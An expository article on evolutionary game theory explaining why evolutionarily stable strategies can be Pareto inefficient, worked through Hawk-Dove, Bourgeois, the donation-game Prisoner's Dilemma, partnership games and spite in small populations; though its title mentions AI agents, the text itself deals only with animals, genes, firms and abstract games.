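# Why evolutionarily stable strategies can be Pareto inefficient: Hawk-Dove, the Prisoner's Dilemma and populations of AI agents

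## Games, selection and what it means for a population to be inefficient

An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is a way of behaving that, once nearly everyone in a population uses it, does better than any rare alternative. Such a strategy can still be Pareto inefficient, leaving every member of the population worse off than the members of another possible population. That other population is not stable, because a rare alternative could take it over.

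The result belongs to evolutionary game theory, a branch of mathematics about populations in which each member's success depends on what the others do. Biologists built it to explain animal behaviour, and economists, anthropologists and philosophers later applied it to customs and beliefs. It assumes selection pressures where classical game theory assumes rational players (Jansson, 2026, *Modelling cultural evolution*), so members of the population don't need to reason about their situation.

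### Games, equilibrium and efficiency

In game theory, a game is a situation in which each player's outcome depends on the other players' decisions as well as their own. The payoff is the number that a strategy earns in an encounter. A two-player game is symmetric if a strategy's payoff depends only on the strategy it meets, and not on which player uses it. We write E(S,T) for the payoff to a player of S who meets a player of T. Four such numbers fully describe a symmetric game with two strategies.

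Jansson gives an example with two companies that split a market worth 4. If both hold their prices, each earns 2. Undercutting costs 1 and attracts all of the rival's customers, so a company that undercuts alone earns 3 and leaves its rival with 0. If both undercut, they split the market again but each pays the cost, so each earns 1. A company earns 1 more by undercutting whatever its rival does, so two rational companies both undercut. Mutual undercutting is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone.

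It is also Pareto inefficient, which means that some other possible outcome makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Here both companies would be better off if they both held their prices. The game is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. This definition of efficiency counts only the players' payoffs, so it leaves out the customers, who would pay more if the companies held their prices.

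### Evolutionary stability

In an evolving population the question is whether a strategy that starts out rare can spread through a population that uses another one, a process that biologists call invasion. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, set out two ways for a strategy to resist. S is an ESS if, for every other strategy T, one of these holds:

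- E(S,S) > E(T,S), which means that S does better against S than T does; or
- E(S,S) = E(T,S), so that the two do equally well against S, but E(S,T) > E(T,T), which means that S does better against T than T does against itself.

Suppose a small share ε of the population plays T, the rest play S, and everyone meets partners at random. A player of S then earns (1−ε)E(S,S) + εE(S,T) on average, and a player of T earns (1−ε)E(T,S) + εE(T,T). When ε is tiny, the first term matters far more than the second, so the strategy that does better against S earns more on average. The rare encounters with T affect which strategy earns more only if S and T do equally well against S.

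A group of invaders is "tiny" if its share of the population is below the incumbent strategy's invasion barrier. This barrier is a positive share below which any single invading strategy earns less than the incumbent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), Hofbauer and colleagues proved in 1979 that a strategy is an ESS exactly when it has such a barrier. A large enough group of invaders may still succeed.

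Every ESS is a Nash equilibrium when played against itself, but a Nash equilibrium can fail to be an ESS because a rival strategy may do equally well against it and spread by drift. A game can have several ESSs, and the population's starting mix of strategies then determines which one it reaches. Some games, such as Rock-Scissors-Paper, have none. An ESS can also be a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities.

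Stability depends on how S and T fare in the same population. Neither condition compares E(S,S) with E(T,T), the payoffs that determine whether a population of S is better off than a population of T.

### The replicator equation

The ESS conditions leave out how a population moves. The usual description is the replicator equation, which mathematicians introduced in the late 1970s:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

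Here xᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy i, and dxᵢ/dt is the rate at which that share changes. fᵢ is the average payoff to strategy i given the present mix of partners, and f̄ is the mean payoff over the whole population. A strategy's share grows when it earns more than the mean and shrinks when it earns less. The factor xᵢ is there because copies come from existing users, so a rare strategy spreads slowly and an absent one stays absent. Every ESS is a stable resting point of this equation, but Novak, Chatterjee and Nowak (2013) point out in *Density games* that some stable resting points are not ESSs.

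Which strategy spreads depends only on the difference fᵢ − f̄, not on the general level of payoffs. Comparing two small games from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this. Their names, "Gain" and "Loss", refer to the change in the mean payoff.

| Payoff to | Gain game, against A | Gain game, against B | Loss game, against A | Loss game, against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
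| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100 |

In both games, A and B do equally well against B, and A earns one unit more than B against A, so A is an ESS and B is not. If x is the share of A, the payoff advantage of A over B is x, and the replicator equation becomes dx/dt = x²(1 − x). A few players of A who enter a population of B spread slowly while they seldom meet one another and eventually take over, following the same path in both games.

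Selection acts identically in the two games, but its effect on the mean payoff differs. As x goes from 0 to 1, the mean payoff rises from 1 to 2 in the Gain game, where it is 1 + x², and falls from 100 to 1 in the Loss game, where it is 100(1 − x) + x².

The same holds for any number of strategies. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount from every strategy's payoff against strategy j leaves the payoff differences between strategies unchanged. A strategy that harms all its partners equally can therefore greatly lower the mean payoff without slowing its own spread. This is probably the shortest explanation of why a stable population can be inefficient.

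The equation assumes that the game is the only source of differences in reproduction, as Tarnita and Traulsen (2025) stress in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*. If one type also grows faster independently of any encounter, the equation can predict the wrong winner, and a strategy that loses the game may survive.

### Inheritance, imitation and learning

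Fitness here means the rate at which a strategy is copied, whether by inheritance or imitation. Under inheritance, offspring carry their parent's strategy, and payoff is its contribution to the number of offspring. Under imitation, strategies can spread without births or deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rule from Schlag (1998) in which each player picks another at random and compares their latest payoffs. If the other player did better, the first adopts the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. A large population that follows this rule obeys the replicator equation, so the mathematics used for genetic inheritance also applies to learned behaviour.

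Learning differs from inheritance and imitation in that players work out which strategies would do well. Under one such rule, players switch to any strategy whose expected payoff exceeds the population's mean, even if nobody uses it yet. Unlike imitators, they need to know all the available strategies and their payoffs. Under pure inheritance or imitation, an efficient but vulnerable population lasts until a mutation or a newcomer introduces the invading strategy, whereas players who can calculate will find that strategy themselves. However, under some of these learning rules, a strategy that does worse than another against every opponent can persist, which cannot happen under the replicator equation if all strategies are present at the start.

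Copying can also be independent of payoff. Jansson models visitors who choose among five restaurants only by how many guests each already has. If they favour the fuller ones more than proportionately, one restaurant comes to dominate, regardless of its food. The ESS conditions don't apply to such a process, because they require that success, by some measure, makes copying more likely.

### Comparing two populations

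Pareto's criterion was designed for comparing outcomes that affect the same parties, like the two companies. Two populations that selection might produce, perhaps many generations apart, contain different individuals, so calling one worse than the other means that its typical member gets a lower payoff.

A "typical" member can be any member of the population, because all members have the same expected payoff. This is true when everyone uses the same strategy, and also in a stable mixture, where each strategy present earns the mean. Any member of the worse population therefore has a lower expected payoff than any member of the better one. This comparison does not cover the transition from one population to the other. In the Loss game, the first players of A earn about 100, as their neighbours do, and payoffs fall as A becomes common.

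Payoff also differs from welfare. Maynard Smith noted that game theorists who study people struggle to put money and injury on one scale, whereas biologists can measure an animal's payoffs by their contribution to reproductive success. This makes the theory workable, but we can learn little about how an animal's life goes by counting its offspring.

Even when payoffs measure reproduction, they may be relative to an alternative. Maynard Smith analysed contests in which two animals display until one gives up. The winner gains v, and both lose fitness through the time spent. In the stable strategy, each animal sets a random limit on the loss it will accept, with an average of v, and the mean payoff is exactly zero. On average, the two contestants together lose as much by displaying as the prize is worth, while a coin toss would have given each v/2 on average without any loss. A contestant with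 a payoff of zero does not necessarily starve, because if the prize is a territory, v is its advantage over the next best one available. The contestant then does as well as if it had gone to the poorer territory at once.

A low mean payoff also doesn't have to shrink the population. Novak and colleagues explain that the standard replicator equation keeps the population size constant by varying the death rate. In a population of fixed size, individuals lose payoff through injury or wasted time and energy, but the growth rate stays the same. Novak and colleagues also study a model in which payoff determines how many individuals the environment can support. A population with a single strategy then settles at a size equal to that strategy's payoff against itself, so inefficiency does mean fewer individuals. But the condition for a rare strategy to invade is unchanged, and a strategy that supports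 a smaller population can still replace one that supports a larger population.

### From the good of the species to individual advantage

The theory grew out of a puzzle about fighting. Males of many snake species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer crash antlers but hold back when an opponent turns and exposes its side. Biologists such as Julian Huxley explained this restraint as good for the species, since unrestrained fighting would injure too many of its members. According to *Evolution and Theory of Games*, a London Review of Books essay on Maynard Smith's work, this view was already going out of date in the early 1960s, when Konrad Lorenz was writing *On Aggression*. Once biologists began explaining behavior by individual advantage, restrained fighting became a paradox, because an animal that stands to gain by winning ought to fight to win.

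In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) objected that the older explanation of restraint relied on selection between groups, which they thought was effective only in rather special circumstances. They asked whether restraint could benefit the individual, and simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies. Hawk always uses dangerous attacks, while Mouse never uses them and flees if its opponent does. Retaliator fights conventionally unless attacked, then strikes back. Bully attacks first but backs down if its opponent resists. Prober-Retaliator behaves like Retaliator but occasionally tries an attack. Winning earned 60 points and a serious injury lost 100.

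Hawk was not an ESS, because in a population of Hawks a Hawk averaged −19.5 and a Mouse 19.5. Maynard Smith and Price judged that Retaliator was, because no strategy did better among Retaliators than the 29.0 they averaged themselves. However, Mouse also averaged 29.0 there, and since the two also tie in a population of Mice, Retaliator strictly fails the second ESS condition. Maynard Smith and Price knew the consequence, and calculated that if Mice exceed 7 per cent, Prober-Retaliator displaces Retaliator as the main type. The result also depended on how dangerous the weapons were, and raising the chance of serious injury from a single dangerous move from 10 to 90 per cent would make Hawk an ESS.

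They concluded that limited fighting benefits individuals as well as the species. That is true in comparison with a population of Hawks, but the same payoff table includes a population that does better than the stable one. Bullies average 41.5 against each other because their contests end quickly, while Retaliators average 29.0. A population of Bullies cannot last, however, since a Hawk that enters it averages 74.6. Individual advantage can therefore explain why animals limit their fighting, but it does not guarantee that selection leads to the kind of restraint with the highest average payoff.

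Later accounts usually reduce the model to two strategies, Hawk and a peaceful type now called Dove. Broom and Křivan's *Biology and Evolutionary Games* shows that in this version, when fighting does more harm than the prize is worth, the stable population always has a lower average payoff than a population of Doves would, and Hawks can always invade the Doves.

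## Hawk-Dove: how much the stable mixture loses

Two animals meet over a resource worth V, such as a territory. A Hawk attacks and fights until it wins or suffers a serious injury, which reduces its payoff by C. A Dove displays, but leaves if its opponent attacks. Two Hawks of equal strength each have an even chance of gaining V or losing C, so each gets (V − C)/2 on average. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes the whole resource, and two Doves share it. The table shows these payoffs from *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games* (Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers, 2026), with an example where V = 4 and C = 6.

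| Payoff to | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove | Example, against a Hawk | Example, against a Dove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V | −1 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 | 0 | 2 |

### The stable share of Hawks

Let p be the share of Hawks, and suppose that animals meet at random. (Relatives often share a strategy, so if they meet each other more often than chance, the stable share of Hawks is lower.) The average payoffs are:

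Hawk: p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V

Dove: (1 − p)V/2

Subtracting the second from the first gives the Hawks' advantage, (V − pC)/2. Hawks therefore spread when p is below V/C and decline when p is above it. If C is larger than V, the population settles at p = V/C. In the example this is 2/3, and both types average a payoff of 0.67.

Imitation also leads to the stable mixture. The lecture notes *Introduction to Game Theory* include a simulation of 200 players, 20 of them Hawks at the start, with V = 2 and C = 3. As players copy others who are doing better, the share of Hawks rises from a tenth to around two thirds.

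### Where the payoff goes

The mean payoff over the whole population is

V/2 − p²C/2

The first term, V/2, doesn't depend on the share of Hawks, because the two contestants in every encounter receive exactly one resource between them. The second term is the average loss from injury. Two Hawks meet in a share p² of encounters, and one of them then loses C, which averages C/2 per contestant. Populations with different shares of Hawks therefore differ in average payoff only because of injuries.

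In *Nullclines, Subnullclines and the Asymptotic and Transient Attractors in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics*, Argasinski, Bedi and Broom (2026) derive the same two terms from a model in which the reward is offspring and the cost is a risk of death. They also show that V need not be constant. In their model a newborn survives only if it finds a free nest site, so winning is worth less in a crowded population, while the risk of dying in a fight stays the same. Crowding therefore lowers the share of Hawks at which the two types do equally well.

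In the example, 4/9 of encounters are fights between Hawks, and injuries in these fights reduce each contestant's payoff by 3 on average. This lowers the mean payoff by 1.33, from the 2 that everyone would earn in a population of Doves to 0.67. The fraction lost, two thirds, always equals the stable share of Hawks, because the mean payoff at p = V/C is (V/2)(1 − V/C).

In a population of Doves, each earns 2, but a single Hawk would earn 4, so Hawks spread. At first they barely lower the mean payoff, because a Hawk that takes the whole resource from a Dove gains 2 and the Dove loses 2. The mean falls when Hawks meet each other. When Hawks make up a tenth of the population, they earn 3.5, Doves earn 1.8, and the mean is still 1.97.

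Hawks earn more than 2 until their share reaches 40 per cent. Beyond that point every animal is worse off than it would be in an all-Dove population, but Hawks still earn more than Doves and so continue to spread. When half the population are Hawks, for instance, Hawks earn 1.5 and Doves earn 1.

### Dawkins's version

A population with some Hawks can have a higher mean payoff than one with only Doves. The biologist Richard Dawkins used different payoffs, which the handout *Hawk/Dove example from Dawkins* works through. A Hawk earns −25 against a Hawk and 50 against a Dove, while a Dove earns 0 against a Hawk and 15 against a Dove. The prize is worth 50, so two Doves would get 25 each if they shared it without loss, but in Dawkins's story each loses 10 by wasting time on a long display.

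If a fraction p of the population are Hawks, Hawks now average 50 − 75p and Doves 15 − 15p. These are equal at p = 7/12, where everyone earns 6.25 on average, compared with 15 in a population of Doves. The mean payoff, 15 + 20p − 60p², rises at first as Hawks appear and peaks at 16.67 when one animal in six is a Hawk.

A few Hawks raise the mean payoff because they save time. A Hawk and a Dove earn 50 between them, whereas two Doves earn only 30. Two Hawks together lose 50, so the benefit disappears once Hawks often meet. When the mean is highest, Hawks average 37.5 and Doves 12.5, and even the Doves get twice as much as in the stable mixture. This population doesn't last either, since Hawks earn three times as much as Doves and spread. It also isn't better for everyone than a population of only Doves, because each Dove would earn 15 there.

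A second example in the same handout shows that a stable mixture can also be efficient. It treats two variants of a human gene as players. One copy of the sickling variant protects against malaria, and two copies cause sickle cell anaemia. The handout assigns invented fitnesses of 1.8 to people with two normal copies, 2.1 to people with one of each and 0.1 to people with two sickling copies. As in Hawk-Dove, each variant can invade a population of the other, and the mixture settles at a sickling share of 3/23, or about 13 per cent.

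Mean fitness is then 1.84, compared with 1.8 in a population without the sickling variant, and no other mix of the two variants does better. In Hawk-Dove, a Hawk gains at the expense of the Dove it drives away, but two gene variants in the same person always receive the same payoff, so neither can gain in this way.

### Individuals who mix and mixtures of pure types

The Hawk share is 2/3 if two thirds of the animals always play Hawk and the rest always play Dove, or if every animal plays Hawk with probability 2/3 in each contest. If animals meet at random, fights are equally common in both populations and the mean payoff is the same, 0.67.

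In the population of pure types, though, Hawks and Doves get the same average payoff in different ways. A Hawk wins the resource in two thirds of its contests and is seriously injured in the remaining third. A Dove gets half the resource in a third of its contests and nothing in the others, but it is never injured.

The replicator equation doesn't determine which mix of strategies the population will end up with. Once Hawk makes up a share V/C of all actions, every strategy earns the same payoff, however often it plays Hawk or Dove, so selection no longer favors any of them. According to *Evolutionary games* (2018), all the mixed strategies present at the start then remain in the population indefinitely.

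In a finite population, chance eventually eliminates some strategies. In simulations by Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith in 1998, individuals who mixed Hawk and Dove were more likely to take over, but their chance of doing so stayed well short of certainty however large the population was. Theorists had argued that random fluctuations would favour these mixers, and that they would almost certainly take over in a large population.

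Nunn and colleagues explained this with a model of a fixed number of animals, K. When two animals meet, one replaces the other, and the one whose strategy has the higher expected payoff is somewhat more likely to survive. They set C = 2V, which makes the stable share of Hawk actions 1/2, and included pure Hawks, pure Doves and mixers who play each action half the time. Random births and deaths keep pushing the share of Hawk actions away from 1/2, and selection quickly brings it back. These returns slightly favour the mixers on average. Both this bias and the random drift weaken as the population grows, but their relative strength stays the same, so a larger population doesn't make the mixers more likely to win.

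Nunn and colleagues derive a formula for the mixers' chance of taking over. If the three types start out equally common, that chance is about 51 per cent, compared with 33 per cent without the bias. If the mixers don't take over, they die out and leave a mixture of pure Hawks and pure Doves. Simulations of a population of 2,000 agreed with the formula.

The longer-run outcome depends on which strategies mutation can produce. If only these three types are possible, mixers should dominate, because a single mixer that appears among pure types has a small chance of taking over, roughly proportional to 1/K, while a few pure Hawks and Doves among mixers have almost no chance.

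Mutation may instead produce animals that play Hawk with any probability. Two types can then coexist for a very long time if one plays Hawk more often than V/C and the other less often, because the expected time until one disappears grows exponentially with K. Pure Hawks also greatly weaken the selection pressure on the other animals to move towards V/C. Lasting mixtures can therefore arise by chance. The mean payoff is the same in all these populations because they have the same share of fights.

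### Ownership as a cue

So far the contestants could not tell their roles apart. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) analyses contests in which they can, for instance because one of them was there first. One possible strategy is Bourgeois, which means fighting as the owner and yielding as the intruder. When two Bourgeois players meet, the owner keeps the resource without a fight. A player who is the owner half the time therefore averages V/2, the same as a Dove among Doves.

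Unlike Dove, Bourgeois is an ESS when C is larger than V. A Hawk in a Bourgeois population has to fight owners in half its contests, and in the other half it meets intruders, who leave. Its payoff is therefore the average of a Hawk's payoffs against a Hawk and against a Dove, as *Explanations of Payoffs to Bourgeois* sets out. With V = 4 and C = 6, this is 1.5. By the same reasoning, a Dove averages 1, while a Bourgeois player earns 2.

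Bourgeois can also spread from the inefficient mixture of Hawks and Doves. The first Bourgeois player averages 0.67 like everyone else, because every strategy earns the same in that mixture. But Bourgeois players earn 2 when they meet each other, while the Hawks and Doves average 1.33 against them. By the second ESS condition, the mixture is therefore no longer stable once animals can recognise ownership and act on it, and in this case selection removes the whole loss.

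The cue doesn't have to reflect strength or need. Any difference will do if both contestants can see it, and the opposite convention, in which owners yield and intruders fight, also earns V/2. Each convention is stable against the other. Suppose an animal follows the opposite rule in a Bourgeois population. As an intruder it fights the owner and earns −1 on average in the example, and as an owner it shares the resource with an equally peaceful intruder and earns 2. Its average is 0.5, while the Bourgeois players around it earn 2. Parker and Rubenstein add in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* that either convention is stable only if fighting would do enough damage.

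In practice the two conventions may not be equally good. If intruders always win, a resource changes hands whenever a newcomer arrives, which takes time that the model leaves out. Evidence that animals use a purely arbitrary cue at all is tentative. *Zebra Spiders May Use Uncorrelated Asymmetries to Settle Contests*, a note in *The American Naturalist*, presents this only as a possibility.

The convention gives every animal an average payoff of V/2 only if each is the owner in half of its contests. If some are always owners and others always intruders, the mean payoff in the example is still 2, but the intruders earn nothing. They would get 0.67 in the mixture of Hawks and Doves, so the convention raises the mean payoff but leaves them worse off.

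Permanent intruders also have less reason to follow the convention. An animal that yields every time may never breed, so it has little to lose by fighting. Maynard Smith and Price had already considered a species in which each animal fights only once in its life, so that retreating unhurt is as bad for it as a serious injury. In their simulated contests, this change would make Hawk the best strategy.

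### How the loss depends on the cost of injury

The average payoff in the stable mixture of Hawks and Doves rises as the cost of injury increases. The table varies that cost and keeps V at 4, so a population of Doves would always average 2.

| Cost of injury, C | Stable share of Hawks | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

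The loss is greatest when the harm from an injury, C, equals the value of the resource. All the animals then fight, and the injuries cancel out everything they win. Above that point, more harmful injuries make fights so much rarer that the total damage falls. When C is 40, only one encounter in a hundred is a fight, and the population gets 90% of what it would get if all the animals were Doves.

If V is larger than C, the Hawks' advantage of (V − pC)/2 is positive at every value of p, so no Doves remain. The teaching page *Hawks & Doves* uses V = 10 and C = 5. A Hawk then earns 10 against a Dove and 2.5 against another Hawk, while a Dove earns 5 and 0 against the same opponents. The stable population consists entirely of Hawks, who average 2.5, half of what Doves would earn among themselves. Since the mean payoff falls whenever the share of Hawks rises, selection reduces it to its lowest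 possible value.

When the loss from injury exceeded the value of the prize, each type did better when it was rare, so some Doves remained. With V above C, fighting is the better choice against any opponent, although both contestants would be better off if neither fought, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. Ownership no longer helps, because a Hawk in a Bourgeois population would average 6.25 while the Bourgeois players earn 5.

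## The Prisoner's Dilemma: why altruists are invaded and the average falls

The simplest Prisoner's Dilemma is the donation game, in which two players meet once and each decides whether to help the other. Helping lowers the giver's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b, with b larger than c. A cooperator helps and a defector doesn't, but both accept any help they get. Cooperation is called altruistic here because of these effects on payoffs, whatever the giver's motive.

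The table gives the payoffs from *Prisoner's Dilemma on Real Social Networks* (2020), with an example where b = 3 and c = 1. A negative payoff means a player leaves fewer copies than it would have without the encounter.

| Payoff to | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Example, against a cooperator | Example, against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | b − c | −c | 2 | −1 |
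| Defector | b | 0 | 3 | 0 |

A game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if defecting against a cooperator gives the highest payoff, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection and, last, cooperating with a defector. Broom and Křivan point out that this order makes defection the only ESS, even though mutual cooperation gives both players a higher payoff than mutual defection.

### How defectors spread

Let x be the share of cooperators, and suppose again that players meet at random in a large population. Everyone then receives help in a fraction x of encounters, which is worth 3x on average. Cooperators also pay 1 each time, so the average payoffs are:

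Cooperator: 3x − 1

Defector: 3x

A defector earns c more than a cooperator (1 in this example), whatever the mix of the two. If x is the share of cooperators, the replicator equation is dx/dt = −cx(1 − x), so x falls from any starting point between 0 and 100 per cent.

| Share of cooperators | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.97 | 2.97 | 1.98 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
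| 1% | −0.97 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

In a population of cooperators, everyone earns 2. The first defector earns 3, so it leaves more copies than the cooperators do. As defectors spread, both types receive less help and their payoffs fall, but defectors always earn 1 more than cooperators. Once more than a third of the population defects, even the defectors earn less than 2. They still earn more than cooperators, so they keep spreading until everyone defects and earns 0.

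Unlike in Hawk-Dove, nobody gets hurt in this game, so the loss consists entirely of help that players no longer give. A cooperator who appears among the defectors can't restore that help, because the cooperator earns −1 while the defectors earn about 0.

The benefit b has no effect on how fast defectors take over. If help gave the partner 100 and still took 1 from the helper, the share of cooperators would follow the same path, but the mean payoff would fall from 99 to 0. As in the Loss game, a strategy doesn't spread more slowly when it does more harm to others.

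Cooperation also dies out under some dynamics other than the replicator equation. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) considers imitation rules under which strategies with higher payoffs always grow faster. Any such rule eliminates a strategy that earns less than another in every possible population mix, as cooperation does here.

### Why the mean payoff can fall

It may seem odd that the average falls while the strategy with the higher payoff spreads. Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, splits the change in the mean into two parts. The mean is the sum of each strategy's share times its payoff, so it can change because the shares change or because the payoffs do:

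df̄/dt = Σ fᵢ (dxᵢ/dt) + Σ xᵢ (dfᵢ/dt)

In the first sum, we can replace dxᵢ/dt with xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) from the replicator equation. Because the deviations from the mean average out to zero, the sum equals Σ xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)², the variance of payoffs in the population. Variance is never negative, so selection could never lower the mean if payoffs stayed fixed while the shares changed.

The second sum is the effect of the changing mix on everyone's payoffs, which can be positive or negative. When half the players in the donation game are cooperators, cooperators earn 0.5 and defectors earn 1.5, so the mean payoff is 1 and the variance is 0.25. The share of cooperators, x, falls at a rate of 0.25. Since each player's payoff includes 3x, this lowers all payoffs at a rate of 0.75. The mean payoff therefore changes at a rate of 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5.

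For any mix, the first term is c²x(1 − x) and the second is −bcx(1 − x). The second is larger in size whenever b exceeds c, meaning that help gives the recipient more than the helper loses. Over the whole invasion, the first term adds 1 and the second subtracts 3, so the average falls from 2 to 0. Each defector who replaces a cooperator saves 1 by not helping and deprives others of 3.

The first term is related to the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the biologist and statistician R. A. Fisher stated in 1930. The theorem equates the rate of increase in fitness with the genetic variance in fitness. Grafen (2020) explains in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* that this applies only to the part of the change in mean fitness that is due to natural selection, and that the relevant variance is additive, meaning that it comes from the separate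 effects of genes added together. Some readers mistakenly took the theorem to describe the total change in a population's mean fitness, which would mean that selection never lowers it.

George Price, who had worked with Maynard Smith on animal conflict, established this reading in 1972, though he admitted he was disappointed that the theorem covered only part of the change. Fisher had attributed the rest to "deterioration of the environment", and each member's environment includes the other members of the population. *The purpose of adaptation* illustrates this with individuals who gain by being selfish. Selection favours the most selfish, which by itself raises average fitness, but everyone then has more selfish neighbours, and average fitness falls overall.

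The geneticist Sewall Wright also recognised that selection can lower mean fitness when a type's fitness depends on how common it is. *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* derives his point from how the mean changes when one type becomes slightly more common. This change is the difference between the two types' fitnesses plus the average effect on everybody's fitness. For cooperators in the donation game, these terms are −1 and +3, so more cooperators would raise the mean. But selection depends only on the −1, so cooperators become rarer.

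*The impact of random frequency-dependent mutations on the average population fitness* distinguishes whether a mutant can invade from whether it raises average fitness. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a defecting mutant invades a population of cooperators and lowers its average fitness. The replicator equation describes only selection among strategies within a population. Selection between a population of cooperators and one of defectors would require a process that acts on whole populations.

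*The concurrent evolution of cooperation and the population structures that support it* (2012) finds the same conflict within groups that play a Prisoner's Dilemma or Snowdrift. Snowdrift is a game of cooperation in which, as in Hawk-Dove, each type does better when it is rare. In both games, mean fitness is highest when everyone cooperates, but selection within the group eliminates cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma and keeps only some of them in Snowdrift.

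Mean fitness is only one measure of how well a population does. *The stagnation paradox* observes that "population fitness" has no single definition and might also mean the ability to recover after a drought or heavy harvesting. It calls it naive to believe that selection will always favour this ability.

### When partners share the same payoff

Selection does raise the mean payoff in one class of games, and comparing the two terms shows why. The first term multiplies the change in each strategy's share by what its users earn. When players meet in random pairs, the second term multiplies the same change by the average payoff those users bring to their partners. In the donation game, a defector earns more than a cooperator but brings its partners less, so the two terms have opposite signs.

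If both partners always receive the same payoff, a strategy brings others as much as it earns. The two terms are then equal, and the mean payoff rises at a rate of twice the variance in payoff. Schlag (1994), in *Evolution in Partnership Games, an Equivalence Result*, calls these partnership games and cites a proof that the average payoff strictly increases until the population stops changing. This is the game-theoretic form of Fisher's theorem.

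Suppose the players of the donation game had to split their joint payoff equally, with each pair's total unchanged. Two cooperators would still earn 2 each and two defectors 0. A cooperator and a defector, who used to earn −1 and 3, would now get 1 each. Cooperators would average 1 + x and defectors x, so cooperators would earn 1 more in every mix and take over. With half the population cooperating, both terms would be +0.25, and the mean would rise at a rate of 0.5, as fast as it fell before.

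Selection maximised mean fitness in the sickle-cell example because the gene variants share their payoff in this way. *The Complexity of Genetic Diversity* (2014) describes evolving genes as players in a game of this kind, where social welfare is the game's potential, a quantity that selection keeps increasing.

Even here, selection may not reach the best outcome. Schlag proves that the stable sets of strategies in partnership games are exactly the locally efficient ones, which do better than any nearby mix. Suppose two players can work together only if they choose the same tool. Both earn 1 if they choose the old tool, 2 if they choose the new one, and 0 if their choices differ. If more than two thirds of the population use the old tool, its users earn more, and selection raises the mean only to 1. A few users of the new tool can't spread, although everyone would earn 2 if they all used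 it. The best outcome is also always stable, but selection reaches it only if the population starts close enough to it.

Partnership games also help to explain why selection can look like optimisation even when it makes everyone worse off. The first section showed that adding a fixed amount to all payoffs against one opponent leaves the path of selection unchanged. In the donation game, we can subtract 3 from the payoffs against a cooperator and add 1 to those against a defector. Two cooperators then earn −1 each, two defectors 1 each, and a mixed pair 0 each, so partners always receive the same payoff. The mean payoff of this altered game is 1 − 2x, which rises as cooperators disappear. Selection therefore maximises the mean payoff of the altered game, while the mean payoff of the original game, 2x, falls.

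### Why small populations can do worse

In a small population, unlike a large one, a player's opponents are a large part of its competition, so it can gain an advantage over the competition by harming them, even if this lowers its own payoff somewhat. Biologists call this spite, following W. D. Hamilton.

Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games*, study strategies that no opponent can outscore, which they call insuperable. Every symmetric two-player game has at least one, but it may be a poor choice for a player who wants a high payoff. In one of their examples, strategy A earns 2 against itself and 5 against B, while B earns 4 against A and 8 against itself. B earns more than A against either opponent, and a population of B players earns 8 each. But A outscores B when the two meet, so A is the insuperable strategy.

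If the population consists of one A player and one B player, their payoffs depend only on this encounter. Chalub and Souza assume that the chance of reproducing is proportional to payoff, which gives A a 5/9 chance of taking over. If A does take over, the two A players earn 2 each, whereas two B players would have earned 8 each. A single A player loses its advantage in a population of three, because it still averages 5 while the two B players also meet each other and average 6.

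Hawk is unbeatable in Hawk-Dove because it ties with another Hawk and outscores a Dove, however much injuries cost. Suppose, as in the last section, that the resource is worth 4 and an injury costs 6, and that five players each meet all the others. When only one Dove is left, it earns 0 while each Hawk averages 0.25. Once a Hawk replaces it, all five average −1. In a large population, the stable mixture of Hawks and Doves averages 0.67.

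Cooperators also do worse relative to defectors in a small population. A cooperator can't receive its own help, so all of it goes to its competitors. If everyone in a population of N meets everyone else, a defector's advantage over a cooperator is c + b/(N − 1). In the example, this is 1.03 when N is 100 and 2 when N is 4.

Defectors can spread even where cooperating is in each player's own interest. In a public goods game, each of N players may pay 1 into a pot, which the game multiplies by r and divides equally among all N. If r is larger than N, each contributor gets back more than 1 from their own payment. With N at 4 and r at 6, each player earns 5 if all four contribute. If one holds back, that player's earnings fall to 4.5, but the other three players' earnings fall to 3.5. Chalub and Souza point out that whoever holds back always earns 1 more than the contributors, so if these four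 are the whole population, selection will probably favour holding back. Once nobody contributes, everyone earns 0. Rational players would not stay there, since each could gain 0.5 by contributing alone.

Similarly, in markets with few competitors, a company may sell below cost to drive its rivals out of business. It loses money, but may gain if its rivals fail first.

*How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes Morgan and Steiglitz's 2003 proposal for adding spite to the replicator equation. They subtract β times the opponent's payoff from a player's own, with β between 0 and 1. At β = 0 this is the ordinary equation, and at β = 1 only the difference between the two players' payoffs matters. In the Hawk-Dove example, Hawks take over completely once β exceeds 0.2. A small population has much the same effect, because each opponent is one of only N − 1 competitors in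 a population of N. A single newcomer earns more than the residents under the same condition as with β = 1/(N − 1), which exceeds 0.2 when N is below 6.

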